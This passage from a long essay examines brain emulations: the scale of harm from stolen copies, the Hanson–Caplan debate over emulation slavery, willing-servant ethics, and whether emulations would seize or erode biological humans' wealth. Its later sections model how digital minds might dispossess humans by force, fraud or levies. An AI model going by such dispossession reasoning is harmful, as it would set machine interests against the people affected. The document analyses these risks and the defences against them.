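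The danger therefore depends on how well owners can guard their machines. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, reached a similar conclusion about dangers to the world at large. They judged emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce property rights in processor time, and more likely to destabilise human geopolitics if processor time is easy to steal. They tentatively favoured publishing the technology openly, arguing that this would make it safer if the computers can be kept secure, but perhaps more dangerous if they cannot.

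On Chomanski's account, an emulation is less vulnerable when it can get what it needs from many independent suppliers. But using many suppliers can also make it less secure. An emulation that can move among ten data centres depends less on any one of them, though staff at all ten may then have had a chance to copy it.

### Whether identical suffering counts more than once

The figure of 2,700 years depends on the assumption that each instance's experience counts separately. Kent tests that assumption with a choice between running the emulated life of one person, Alice, many times and running the lives of many different people, all cut off from the outside world. He calls the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value "replication futility", and the weaker view that each repetition is worth less than a new life "replication inferiority". Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, goes further, claiming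 that a person and her duplicate are the same person, who has both sets of experiences.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would not be wrong, because it would add no pain. Bostrom also concludes that when hardware is unreliable or partly parallel, the number of identical experiences can be fractional. The number of victims could then depend on how engineers wired the machine.

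Two of Kent's reasons for valuing identical good lives less than different ones do not carry over to suffering. He feels that a universe with a billion identical Alices is less interesting, and a less good thing to have created, than one with a billion different people, but repetition does not make pain less bad. He also suggests that it may be unfair to give Alice many lives and other people none. The same concern for fairness would count against making Alice bear all the pain.

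His remaining reason is more serious. If consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, the number of machines doing the same processing may make no difference. This is unsettled, and it is hard even to say whether a computer is running a program once or twice, because one could imagine splitting each of its wires in two and calling the result two computers.

The objection that identical instances may count as only one victim would rarely matter in a theft. A thief who wanted work from 1,000 instances would not run them identically, because they would all produce the same work. Once they had different tasks, they would have up to 2.7 years to diverge. Kent argues that tiny differences, such as a briefly altered shade of colour, should not affect the value of a life much, so the objection also applies to near-duplicates. It is strongest for repeated runs of one experiment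 and for backups running in step. Even in those cases, someone who thought it equally likely that 1,000 identical instances were 1,000 victims or only one should expect about 500 victims.

Time raises a similar doubt. Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* treats it as an open question whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or as the subject feels it. The two doubts together change the size of the theft a millionfold:

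| How time counts | Each instance counts separately | All instances count as one |
|---|---|---|
| As the emulation experiences it | About 2,700 years | About 2.7 years |
| By the clock | About 2.7 years | 1 day |

Subjective time seems a better measure of harm than clock time. If someone runs an emulation in pain at half speed, it has exactly the same experience, yet the harm measured in clock time would double. The instances of an emulation stolen for labour would also diverge, so the top left figure is the most reasonable one for that crime.

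### What emulations could do to a biological human

Emulations could imprison, injure or kill a biological human by ordinary means, but they could not copy her, speed her up or restore her to an earlier state. To inflict 2,700 years of captivity on biological humans in one day, they would have to lock up a million people, which would be hard to hide. The switch in Chomanski's story gives almost as much control as an owner has over an emulation, but even Balthasar could not copy a child or put the same child through one day a thousand times.

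Killing is an exception, because a biological human has no backup and would lose the rest of her life, while an emulation subjected to the same attack might lose only the minutes since its last backup.

Emulations could also inflict these harms on each other. Once emulations run the data centres, they could steal and torture copies as easily as any human could, and the thief might be a copy of the victim. These harms therefore show that emulations are easier to harm than biological humans, but they suggest that biological humans are the more likely to do harm only while biological humans control the machines. Biological humans would have that control at the start, and they would have to build and test the first damaged versions because there would be no emulations yet to do it.

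Emulations could, however, expose a biological human to all of these harms by scanning her brain against her will. Destructive scanning would kill her body, and her captors could then copy, rerun and isolate the resulting emulation. She could suffer for thousands of subjective years if she survives as that emulation; otherwise, her captors would have killed her and created another person to torment.

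## Whether emulations would be kept as slaves

Most emulations would deal with biological humans mainly through work, so their treatment would depend less on thieves and reckless experimenters than on whether firms could make more money by owning emulations than by hiring them. Being able to copy, reset and delete a worker does not by itself give anyone a reason to mistreat it. Hanson and Caplan, colleagues at George Mason University, argued about this on their blogs in the summer of 2016. Caplan expects most emulations to be slaves, while Hanson expects slavery to be a small part of the emulation economy because he thinks it is a poor way to get complicated work done.

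### Caplan's argument

Caplan (2016) predicts that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He reaches this in five steps:

1. Most biological humans will not see emulations as human, so their legal systems will not either.
2. Humans will at first decide whose brains to copy and what circumstances the copies wake up in. With no moral or legal barrier they will follow their own interests, and slavery will be one of their options.
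3. The only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is ignorance of what each worker can do, especially if the owner can choose docile people to copy.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record what they achieve. He can then demand the same of every later copy and threaten it with horrible pain.
5. Human control will not lapse. Treating emulations well will cost more as their economy grows, and emulations bred for docility, like farm animals, are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

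The third step needs explanation, because slave owners have often used rewards as well as threats. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan argues that they did so because they could not tell who was slacking. An owner who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine-tenths of his slaves. Copies of one person start with the same abilities, so an owner could set a quota that all of them could just meet and punish only those who held back.

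Caplan calls this a great outcome if emulations are not conscious, as he believes. Biological humans would be rich and safe, and emulations would feel no pain. But if he is wrong about consciousness, his five steps describe forced labour and torture on an unprecedented scale. The owners would not learn of the mistake from their workers' behaviour, because they would already have decided to ignore any signs of suffering.

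### Who would agree to the first scans

In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson answers the second step by arguing that, because the first scans destroy the brain, the first people scanned either think of emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or are killed against their will. He expects them to be volunteers with high incomes in a world that forbids slavery. Such people have good alternatives and would not knowingly agree to wake up as property.

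Some people fall outside this dilemma. A dying woman might accept harsh terms as her only alternative to death. Someone who shared Caplan's view of consciousness might sell her scan to support her family, believing that nobody would suffer. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson expects scans of the most promising young children to follow soon after the first scans, and children cannot give the kind of consent his reply depends on.

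Volunteers who got good terms would still need someone to enforce them, because a firm that held their files could secretly run extra copies. Even a few breaches could matter a great deal, since Hanson accepts that if slavery is legal and even one productive emulation is enslaved, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. Firms that wanted the best people would at first have reason to support a law against slavery, because those people would refuse to be scanned without one. That reason would weaken once the firms had the scans. Hanson's reply is therefore a reason to think slavery is less likely at the very start, but it doesn't establish that the protection would last.

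### What an owner can own

Hanson's main reply is that owners would usually gain little from the harshest form of slavery. He treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate property rights, which an owner can hold or give up in different combinations.

| Arrangement | How it works | Where Hanson finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The owner dictates the work, takes the income and routinely threatens pain | Galleys, mines, cotton fields |
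| Mixed control | The slave decides many details, rarely suffers pain and keeps some income or status | Domestic service, complex jobs |
| Debt | The worker chooses a job and a home but owes a fixed payment or a share of earnings | Slaves in southern US cities, sharecroppers |
| Ransom | The owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates | Often ends as a debt to someone else |

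Full control works when the owner can see both what needs doing and whether the slave is doing it. In a complex job, the worker usually knows the details better than the owner and can waste time or do damage unnoticed. Fear may also make the worker focus on whatever the owner measures and neglect the rest. Hanson expects automation to take over much of the simple work, so he thinks most emulations would have complex jobs, in which employers would do about as well with indebted workers as with slaves. He allows that full control would be more efficient in some parts of a very large economy.

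Caplan replies that the research on motivating workers covers people who are free to quit, and that pain is useless against them because they leave. As an example of what terror can achieve when leaving is impossible, he cites Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed and built the bomb quickly. But the scientists may have had other motives, and American scientists had already built a bomb without that threat. Hanson observes that slave labour under Stalin and Hitler was generally unproductive. Caplan agrees but says that the camps existed first to crush enemies and only second to produce output. A comparison of similar people doing similar complex work with and without the threat would settle the matter, but neither man offers one.

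The speed of emulations makes supervision harder than Caplan's fourth step suggests. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, calculated that a human owner who checked his workers once a day would see ordinary emulations only once every three or four of their years, about as often as a shipowner saw crews on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would need emulated overseers, and McCluskey expects them to sympathize with the emulations under them. But Caplan notes that plantation owners picked overseers for their lack of sympathy, and an owner with many scans to choose from could do the same. An owner who tests copies also learns only what they can do on the test. A worker who has spent two subjective years getting to know a customer has knowledge that the test copies never had, and the owner cannot easily tell how much more she could have done with it.

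If Hanson is right, most emulations would not be routinely tortured, though some might be badly treated. He estimates that about 0.3 per cent of people worldwide are enslaved today, mostly in debt bondage. An emulation that started out owing more than it could ever repay might choose its own job but have no prospect of working for itself.

### What the history supports

Hanson based his reply on a quick review of the economics of slavery, and parts of it were wrong. He put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South. The economic historian Bradley Hansen pointed out in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016) that the southern share was far higher, from about 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. Jenny Bourne, another economic historian, puts it at 32 per cent for the slave states as a whole in 1860, with slaves a majority in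 South Carolina and Mississippi. Weber State University's *Selected Statistics on Slavery in the United States* gives 47 per cent for the Lower South. Hanson's number is closer to the share for the whole United States, which The History Guy's *Civil War* puts at 12.8 per cent.

Hanson used the low figure to argue that no past society came close to what Caplan predicts. The corrected figures weaken that argument, because they show that most of a state's inhabitants could be slaves where the main crop suited full control. Past shares are also a poor guide because owners had to capture or raise every slave, and Hanson says that slave populations usually dwindled until a war replenished them. Anyone with an emulation's file could make as many copies as the available hardware could run.

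Hanson also asked why southern owners did not convert slavery into debt, and suggested either that credit markets failed or, more plausibly, that full control was especially productive on plantations. Bradley Hansen replied that historians have described well-developed credit markets that financed slave purchases. Some evidence supports the productivity explanation. The economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that slave farms in the newer southern states were 53 per cent more efficient than free farms, and Bourne attributes part of the profits to gangs of slaves who worked in step under an overseer. But critics attacked Fogel and Engerman's data, and scholars still dispute whether slavery was efficient.

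The law is another possible explanation. According to Bourne, every southern state barred slaves from making contracts, and by 1860 most had banned owners from freeing slaves within the state. Engerman, Sutch and Wright report in *Slavery* that the 1860 census counted 3,018 people freed out of four million. Some owners ignored the rules and let slaves arrange their own employment, but no slave could count on a court to enforce such a bargain against an owner. Debt and ransom are also contracts, so if courts do not recognise emulations as persons, as Caplan predicts, emulations cannot make the agreements that Hanson expects to replace slavery.

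Southern cities offer a rough test of Hanson's view that slavery suits complex work badly. Between 1820 and 1860, the slave share of the population fell in all ten cities for which Engerman and colleagues give figures. The historian Richard Wade thought discipline had become too costly in cities, where slaves could escape more easily. The economist Claudia Goldin thought the cotton boom had drawn slaves back to the farms. Slave prices were rising in both town and country, so Engerman and colleagues think the evidence favours Goldin. In Richmond the slave population grew even in the 1850s, because iron and tobacco works used slave labour. Slavery could evidently survive in industry, at least where the law supported slave owners.

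The evidence on docility is mixed too. Hanson found no data on whether buyers paid more for docile slaves, but Bourne lists temperament among the things that affected prices, and says that runaways, thieves and layabouts sold for less. In Louisiana, a buyer could cancel the sale of a slave who turned out to be a habitual runaway. Skilled slaves sold for 40 to 55 per cent more than others. Buyers paid to avoid trouble, but the size of the skill premium suggests that few would have given up much ability to get obedience.

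Bradley Hansen also corrected Hanson on sexual abuse, a subject Hanson had called "overrated" on the grounds that white men fathered only 1 to 2 per cent of slave babies. Bradley Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure, and that when Black interviewers questioned former slaves, as many as 10 per cent said their father was white. Slave owners used their power for more than raising output. Some owners of emulations would presumably abuse them for pleasure, which a calculation of profit leaves out.

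### The owner's calculation

Suppose an employer can either hire a free emulation or own an equally able one. Let *w* be the free wage, which in a competitive market is about what the emulation's work is worth, and let *u* be its upkeep. Owning it also costs *k* for monitoring and force, and an unwilling worker produces *x* less than a free one. The employer breaks even on the hired emulation, since he pays *w* for work worth *w*. From the one he owns he makes (*w* − *x*) − (*u* + *k*). So slavery pays only if

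*w* − *u* > *k* + *x*.

The left-hand side is what the owner saves by not paying a wage, which is the wage minus upkeep. The right-hand side is what he spends and loses by using force.

In Hanson's mature emulation economy, copying has driven wages down so far that there is almost no surplus. A reader of Hanson's post supposed that emulations earned 0.1 per cent more than their upkeep, and pointed out that monitoring them would consume the whole gain if it cost 0.1 per cent of upkeep. An owner who checked just one task in a thousand by having a second copy repeat it would spend that much on the extra running time.

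Early in the transition, when a few emulations compete with well-paid biological humans, the surplus could be very large. The surplus in the American South fell between the other two cases. Bourne says that the typical slave received about half of the extra output they produced, which would make the surplus roughly equal to upkeep. The table compares the three cases, with upkeep set at 100. It uses invented figures for the cost of monitoring (5) and the reduction in output caused by slavery (a fifth).

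| Case | Free wage | Surplus | Monitoring plus lost output | Owner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the transition | 1,000 | 900 | 205 | 695 |
| American South (roughly) | 200 | 100 | 45 | 55 |
| Mature emulation economy | 100.1 | 0.1 | 25 | −24.9 |

If wages were ten times upkeep, slavery would be profitable even if it cut a worker's output by 80 per cent. That gain disappears as the emulation economy grows and wages fall. In the mature economy, firms that kept reluctant slaves would lose money, and competitors that hired free emulations would drive them out of business. Caplan's fifth step therefore looks wrong for workers who have to be forced.

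Debt would be more profitable than slavery in all three cases if a debtor worked as well as a free person and courts enforced the contract. At the start of the transition, a creditor could take up to 900 from an indebted emulation, compared with 695 from a slave. High wages therefore give people with power over emulations a strong motive to take their earnings, but slavery is not the best way to do it. An owner is likely to choose slavery if no alternative is legally enforceable.

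The earliest emulations would be in a worse position than later ones, because the surplus is largest while biological humans still control the hardware and the courts. There would be far fewer emulations then, and the surplus would shrink as owners made more copies. But a fast emulation could experience even a short calendar period of slavery as longer than a human life.

Emulations would also lack a protection that slaves in the American South had. A prime field hand cost about $1,500 on the eve of the Civil War, and Bourne says this gave owners ample reason to look after their slaves. According to Hanson, owners who thought only of the short term often worked their slaves to death. An emulation's owner could replace it by loading a file, so he would lose almost nothing by ruining a copy.

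### Selecting for obedience

The calculation so far assumes that slaves resist, but Caplan thinks owners would copy people who do not. At a 2016 debate in New York, described in Creators' *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Hanson said that firms would scan the best workers, while Caplan said that they would scan only the most docile, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. Much of Caplan's disagreement with *The Age of Em* comes from this prediction. After checking a few of its pages, he judged the book 80 per cent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson put the figure at 63 per cent and said that it would drop to 31 per cent if Caplan did not think of emulations as robot-like.

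Owners could also make an emulation docile by breaking its will. Caplan recalls that slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", who terrorised them into obedience. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an owner would need to break an emulation only once, because every copy would inherit the fear. Suppose breaking one emulation costs as much as 100 years of upkeep, and the owner then runs a million copies for a year each. That adds 0.01 per cent to each copy's upkeep, a tenth of the surplus even in the mature economy. Monitoring cost, *k*, could therefore fall close to zero, and slavery would be profitable whenever the surplus exceeded the lost output, *x*.

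Hanson argues that docility would tend to make slaves less productive. He cites personality research that links passivity to neuroticism, which goes with lower productivity, and says the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He adds that docility does not suit jobs that require creativity, initiative or persuasion. If owners need docile slaves because rebellions are frequent and costly, he argues, then either the rebellions or the docility will put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers.

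Evidence about average people is weak here, because an owner needs only one docile and brilliant person to copy. How productive that person must be depends on how far wages exceed upkeep. With wages at ten times upkeep, a docile slave who cost nothing to control would be profitable if she produced just over a tenth as much as the best free worker. With wages only 0.1 per cent above upkeep, she would have to produce more than 99.9 per cent as much. The best obedient lawyer may well be more than 0.1 per cent less productive than the best lawyer. In some jobs, however, obedience doesn't reduce output, and there a docile slave could compete even in the mature economy.

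An emulation as docile as Caplan's would hardly need to be enslaved, since it would probably work for its upkeep if offered the job. Caplan's docile slave and Hanson's free worker on a subsistence wage would do the same work and consume almost the same amount, but the free worker would have the right to leave and the right not to be hurt. In the mature economy, denying emulations those two rights would save an employer almost nothing, so whether they had them would depend mainly on the law. Caplan's argument is strongest for the early transition, when the surplus is large and the law might not yet recognise emulations. It is weak as a forecast for the whole era, unless obedient workers who never try to leave count as slaves.

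### The willing servant

Nobody would have to threaten an emulation that wanted to serve, and it might be happy. Philosophers disagree about whether its owner would still be mistreating it, a question that profits cannot settle.

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2020) discusses an imaginary robot butler, Robo-Jeeves, with capacities that would give a human full moral status. He adopts his owner's politics and tastes, and would gladly burn off his own legs to make his owner smile. The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended creating willing servants. He sees nothing wrong with making them if they enjoy the work and their desires are coherent enough to survive careful reflection, just as there is nothing wrong with employing a person who likes washing dishes.

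Schwitzgebel and Garza object that Robo-Jeeves lacks self-respect, because he values his life far below his owner's even though the two are equals. They blame his designers for this. They also expect his attitude to harm him eventually. If he keeps nothing for himself, his owner will have the money for medical care and the place in the bomb shelter, and he will not. And because Robo-Jeeves wants whatever his owner wants, his desires change whenever his owner's do, which leaves him little room to work out what he himself values.

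Schwitzgebel and Garza's other example is about how a servant acquires its wishes. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose makers built it to want to dive into the Sun for science, and it does so joyfully as soon as it is switched on. Second Probe makes the same dive for the same reasons, but only after a childhood, an education and a free choice of career. They think Second Probe's choice is more fully its own, and conclude that a being able to reflect on its values should have an extended opportunity to explore and perhaps change them.

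This distinction separates two kinds of willing emulation. If the owner altered the emulation after the scan, it is like Sun Probe, or worse off, because the owner replaced values it already had. If the owner copied a naturally devoted person, the emulation is closer to Second Probe, because it remembers growing up among people with other values and choosing a life of service. Making it took nothing from it, and a human butler with the same character would not be a victim merely because he loved his job.

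The owner could still wrong the second kind by how he used it. A human butler may tire of service at fifty. An owner who reset his emulation to the same contented morning every day would prevent it from ever tiring of service, and so would deny it the chance to reconsider that Schwitzgebel and Garza think it is due. The owner also could not excuse himself by saying that the servant would not exist without him. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that people would probably have extra obligations to beings they had created.

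Other philosophers condemn willing servitude more broadly. Bales argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing beings with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) compares a class of delighted servants to a race of slaves under a master race. A utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and suffering has less to object to if the servants really are happy, but would still have to count the harm to emulations that an owner terrorised or discarded while searching for a contented one.

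An emulation could be happy in its work and still be free to leave. If one in a hundred left, the employer could replace it by loading another copy. An owner who was sure that his emulations worked willingly would therefore lose little by letting them leave, and if he refused, that would be a reason to doubt their willingness. Emulations would need time to reconsider their work without being reset, and any that left would need hardware and paid work elsewhere. If the law treated an emulation as property, no other employer could hire it without its owner's permission.

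## Whether emulations would respect the property and lives of biological humans

The low wages that would make slavery a poor investment in a mature emulation economy would also put biological humans out of work. In an exchange with the bioethicist James Hughes, published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), Hanson supposed that emulations might earn about $1 a year and doubted that regulation could raise this above $10. No human could live on that, so biological humans would have to rely on what they owned or on what others gave them. Emulations would far outnumber biological humans and eventually be more powerful, so the humans' safety would depend largely on whether emulations left their property alone.

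### Living on capital

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson says most humans would need assets such as stocks, bonds, real estate or patents to survive. A few might find work as servants, whom rich people would employ as status symbols.

Hanson argued in 1994 that emulations would raise the total value of the world's capital even as they cut wages. Someone who owned a little of everything, including shares in firms that lend emulations the money to buy their hardware, could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to diversify early, perhaps by selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a fund. He conceded that many people might not, and that tax laws encourage them to put too much into real estate. He also expects ownership of capital to remain very unequal.

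### Why short people do not kill tall people

Hanson asked in 1994 what would happen if short people revolted one night and killed all the tall people. He thinks short people don't do this because they know that blond people might be killed next, and because some of their best friends are tall. Many groups could take over a society if their members agreed to try, yet such revolts are rare. Some people feared that emulations would refuse to repay their loans and seize everyone else's capital, and Hanson replied that children could do the same to their parents.

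Hanson's *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* uses retirees as an example to explain the reasoning. Workers could agree to kill retired people and take their savings. Organising this would be difficult, so the victims would have to own enough to make it worthwhile. A second attack on some other group would then be easier to organise, and everyone would have more reason to fear being the next target. Victims who live among their attackers would hear of the plan early, so they could retaliate or suggest other victims. Their friends and trading partners would also suffer from their loss.

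The fear of being next deters emulations only if it is large compared with what they could gain. Suppose biological humans own a share *h* of the world's wealth and emulations seize all of it. Each emulation's wealth then grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). Let *q* be the added chance that it later loses everything in a similar attack, now that the law has broken down. Leaving aside the cost of the fighting, an emulation expects to gain only if (1 − *q*)/(1 − *h*) is greater than 1, which simplifies to

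*q* < *h*.

If humans own 1 per cent of the wealth, an added risk of just over 1 per cent makes seizing it a bad bet. If they own 90 per cent, almost no risk would be large enough to deter seizure. Hanson expects the human share to fall, so his argument should get stronger as the era goes on. But Caplan points out in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that humans in Hanson's scenario own most of the wealth, while emulations vastly outnumber them and do all the work. Human property would be least safe after emulations had become the stronger side but before the human share had fallen. Hanson says less about that period because he describes the equilibrium of the new era, not the transition to it, as he explained to Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

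### The comparison with retirees

Hanson compares biological humans to retirees because retired people share the same financial, legal and political institutions as workers. In *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree wants people she likes, low prices and safety from theft, and need not care much how the inhabitants would answer a survey about their values. Hanson thinks her property is safest if the inhabitants settle their own disputes by the same law that protects it. *Chalmers Reply #2* therefore recommends strong enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts, so that later generations would hesitate to break them for fear of undermining contracts in general.

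Hanson's case is helped by the fact that emulations would have retirees of their own. He expects an emulation's mind to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries, when it could retire to a slow and very cheap existence. Like biological humans, retired emulations would be slow, would not work and would live on savings. Working emulations who expected to retire would therefore have a selfish reason to oppose any rule that let workers rob the slow and idle.

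People also spare retirees for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that most people would refuse to rob a powerless minority even if they could do it safely, so the safety of the elderly does not show how well the law would work without compassion. Workers also expect to be old one day, whereas no emulation expects to become a biological human. The essay suggests looking instead at people the majority would not mind robbing, such as criminals and hated minorities. Its author thought these groups usually fare much better than they would without law, but had not studied the question extensively.

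### How separate the two groups would be

Hanson's argument depends on emulations and humans living together, because he thinks violence is more common between groups that live apart. Neighbouring nations go to war, and slaves and segregated classes rebel. He therefore advised letting emulations live, work, lend and trade with everyone else. He warned against banishing them to space or the sea, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property. If biological humans enslaved the first emulations, as Caplan predicts, they would lose the main protection for their own wealth. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib makes a related argument that AIs in general would have less reason to attack humanity if they could own property, make contracts and sue.

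Biological humans might not choose integration. When Hanson asked his law and economics students what kind of robots they wanted, most preferred weak, short-lived, low-status ones. They also said that if he became a robot, he should lose all human privileges.

Even without hostile laws, much in Hanson's own scenario would separate the two groups. He expects biological humans to be pushed away from the places where emulations concentrate, because their means are limited. Fast emulations would find a conversation with a human painfully slow. He also expects few successful mixtures of brain and computer, because biological hardware has too many disadvantages. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that humans would be safer with a wide range of such mixtures, because a single obvious boundary lets the strong guess which side everyone else will join. The strong could also treat a robbery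 across that boundary as a special case, with no obvious next victim. In the inequality above, a clear line between brains and software makes *q* smaller.

The line between emulations and biological humans therefore weakens the protection that emulated retirees would provide. Emulations could keep a strict law of property for themselves but deny its protection to people who had never been scanned, and every emulation would know that this exception did not apply to it.

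### Groups that kept their property and groups that lost it

Some readers of *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* denied that extermination is rare. One cited Carthage, which Rome destroyed in 146 BC, killing or enslaving its people and permanently removing a rival. But Carthage was a foreign state, and Hanson expects more violence between separate peoples. Groups that lived under the same government as a stronger group are a better test.

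| Group | Same law and courts | Economically useful | Clear dividing line | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people today | Yes | Little | No | They keep their property |
| White South Africans after 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | They kept most of it |
| Cherokee, 1830s | No | Little | Yes | The US government removed them from their land |
| Japanese Americans, 1942 | Yes | Yes | Yes | The US government interned them, and many lost homes and farms |
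| Asians in Uganda, 1972 | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Idi Amin expelled them and took their businesses |
| Tutsi in Rwanda, 1994 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Extremists killed more than half a million people |

Access to the courts did not protect Japanese Americans or the Cherokee. Most of the interned Japanese Americans were citizens, yet the Supreme Court upheld their exclusion from the West Coast. The same court had ruled for the Cherokee in 1832, but the government removed them anyway. Economic usefulness did not protect Uganda's Asians either. They ran much of the country's commerce, and the economy suffered after they were expelled.

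Rwanda is the strongest counterexample to Hanson's advice, because friendship and shared institutions there did not protect people whom their attackers could easily identify. Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language, worshipped in the same churches and often married each other. But identity cards recorded who was Tutsi, and men at roadblocks used them to choose whom to kill.

White South Africans kept most of their property despite an equally clear line. They negotiated a constitution with a property clause while they still controlled the army and much of the economy. White farmers in Zimbabwe had also negotiated protection before majority rule in 1980. They kept most of their land for about twenty years, until the government began mass seizures in 2000. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience twenty years in about a week. A few chosen cases cannot show how likely dispossession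 is, but these two suggest that a group about to lose power can bargain for protection and that the protection may not last.

### What speed would do to the risk

Caplan similarly argues that if emulations are psychologically like humans, a small risk of violent conflict in each of their generations becomes a very high risk within one human generation. If each generation lasts 30 subjective years, an era of two calendar years contains about 67 generations. A 1 per cent risk in each gives a 49 per cent chance of at least one conflict during the era.

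That figure depends on how long a generation lasts. Hanson's emulations stay at work for a century or more, and if their generations last 200 years, the era has only ten and the risk is about 10 per cent. He also thinks older minds prefer peace, although poverty would make war more likely. But Caplan expects the risk per generation to rise as emulations develop a separate identity and social circle, and humans would have to survive every generation.

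Emulations could also take human wealth without violence. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum calls Hanson's picture of humans living on investments too optimistic. Baum expects very clever emulations to find a way to take all the humans' income, leaving them to live on welfare or die out. He does not say how. Cleverness alone would not be enough, because emulations would compete with one another, and a dishonest adviser could lose clients to an honest one.

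Fast emulations would still have an advantage over human advisers. An emulated fund manager running at 1,000 times human speed would have a biological human's savings for 333 of his days while she slept for eight hours. She could hire other emulations to watch him, but she could not easily check their work either. Such fraud also needs no coalition of emulations, so emulations' fear of being the next victims would do little to prevent it. Baum's objection is therefore more convincing as a prediction of widespread cheating than of a single seizure. The extent of the cheating would depend on whether courts run by emulations punished those who robbed humans.

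### Twenty thousand dollars

Someone with modest savings could become very rich if nobody cheated her. Suppose a woman has $20,000 in a fund that grows as fast as the economy, which doubles every month. At the start of each month she withdraws $2,000 to live on. After *n* months she has

4,000 + 16,000 × 2*ⁿ* dollars,

or about $65.5 million after a year. A neighbour who started with $4,100 would have about $414,000 by then. Another who started with $3,900 would be unable to pay for the sixth month. The line between wealth and destitution would be two months' living costs.

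Caplan doubts that the economy could double even once a year, because of political, technological and social bottlenecks. A reader replied at Econlib (2016) that emulations need only hardware, electricity and connected real estate, and that people could plausibly double all three in a month. Slower growth would be harder on small savers. If the economy doubled once a year, the woman would need about $36,000 to avoid running out of money.

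Small changes in taxes or prices could ruin a biological human living on her savings if they happened on the emulations' schedule. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar month is about 83 subjective years, so an economy that doubles monthly grows by only about 0.8 per cent per subjective year. Emulations might consider a levy of 1 per cent per subjective year modest, but it would take more than her savings earned. If her rent and food costs rose by 0.8 per cent each subjective year, they would double every month.

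| Case | What happens to $20,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed prices, no levy | About $65.5 million after a year |
| Levy of 1% per calendar year | About $64.9 million after a year |
| Levy of 1% per subjective year | She cannot pay for the seventh month |
| No levy, living costs double monthly | She cannot pay for the eleventh month |

Emulations with savings would resist a general levy of 1 per cent per subjective year, because it would cost them more than their capital earned. They would not have that reason to resist a levy on biological humans alone. Rising prices could also erode what biological humans can afford, without any vote. Hanson once calculated that billions of tiny emulations could live in a single high-rise, so land far from their cities might stay cheap for a while. But an economy thousands of times larger than today's would probably compete for farmland too, for power stations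 or materials.

### People who own nothing

Hughes objected that Hanson's scenario offers little to people without capital. He asked Hanson to consider it from the perspective of the billions who live on a few dollars a day. Hughes said even he, with money in mutual funds, would feel at the mercy of unaccountable elites. He wanted a guaranteed basic income for everyone and laws to slow the transition.

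Hanson denied that he opposed redistribution, and pointed out that his 1994 essay had preferred taxing emulations to banning them. He found it hard to decide who the poor were. If each copy were counted separately, emulations would have the lowest incomes, so taxing them to support biological humans would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. At his figure of $1 a year for an emulation's wages, the woman's living costs of $24,000 a year would equal the pay of 24,000 emulations. If incomes were instead counted by clan (all the copies of one original person), the most-copied emulations might be the richest of all. Hughes replied that he would take from the rich and give to the poor, whether they were emulated or biological.

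Hughes's rule avoids part of this difficulty if it is applied to capital. If humans held most of the wealth, a tax on large fortunes would fall mainly on rich humans and take little from emulations on a subsistence wage. The burden would also shrink quickly. If keeping every biological human alive took 40 per cent of world output when the monthly doublings began, it would take 0.01 per cent a year later, provided that food and housing had not become more expensive. People without savings would be in most danger in the first few months, when wages had collapsed but supporting everyone still took a large share of output.

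Hanson was also inclined to think that humans' greater needs should count for less if they refused to become emulations, who are cheaper to support. Hughes agreed that refusal would weaken their case, but he thought it a political mistake to present everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. Hanson told io9 that emulations' charity might consist mainly of offering humans the chance to become emulations. As long as scanning destroys the brain, anyone who believes that uploading is death, as most philosophers in the 2020 survey did, would see this as an offer to kill them. Refusing such an offer is different from refusing a job, so they would still have a claim to be fed.

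### Theft, taxes and high prices

Theft is the clearest case of mistreatment. An emulation that killed a human for her shares, or falsified her accounts, would wrong her even if it put the money to better use. (Whether emulations could have a good moral reason to move resources away from humans is a separate question.)

Taxes are harder to judge. A tax on capital becomes dispossession if lawmakers aim it at biological humans or set it so high that they cannot survive. If it falls on everyone's capital and leaves people enough to live on, it is not mistreatment, even if biological humans would rather keep the money. Two readers of *Chalmers Reply #2* described other ways of dispossessing humans that could be lawful and still wrong. One suggested that hyperinflation could wipe out inherited wealth. The other imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes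 machines. They would subsidise the humans already alive, but any born later would have to buy oxygen at the market price.

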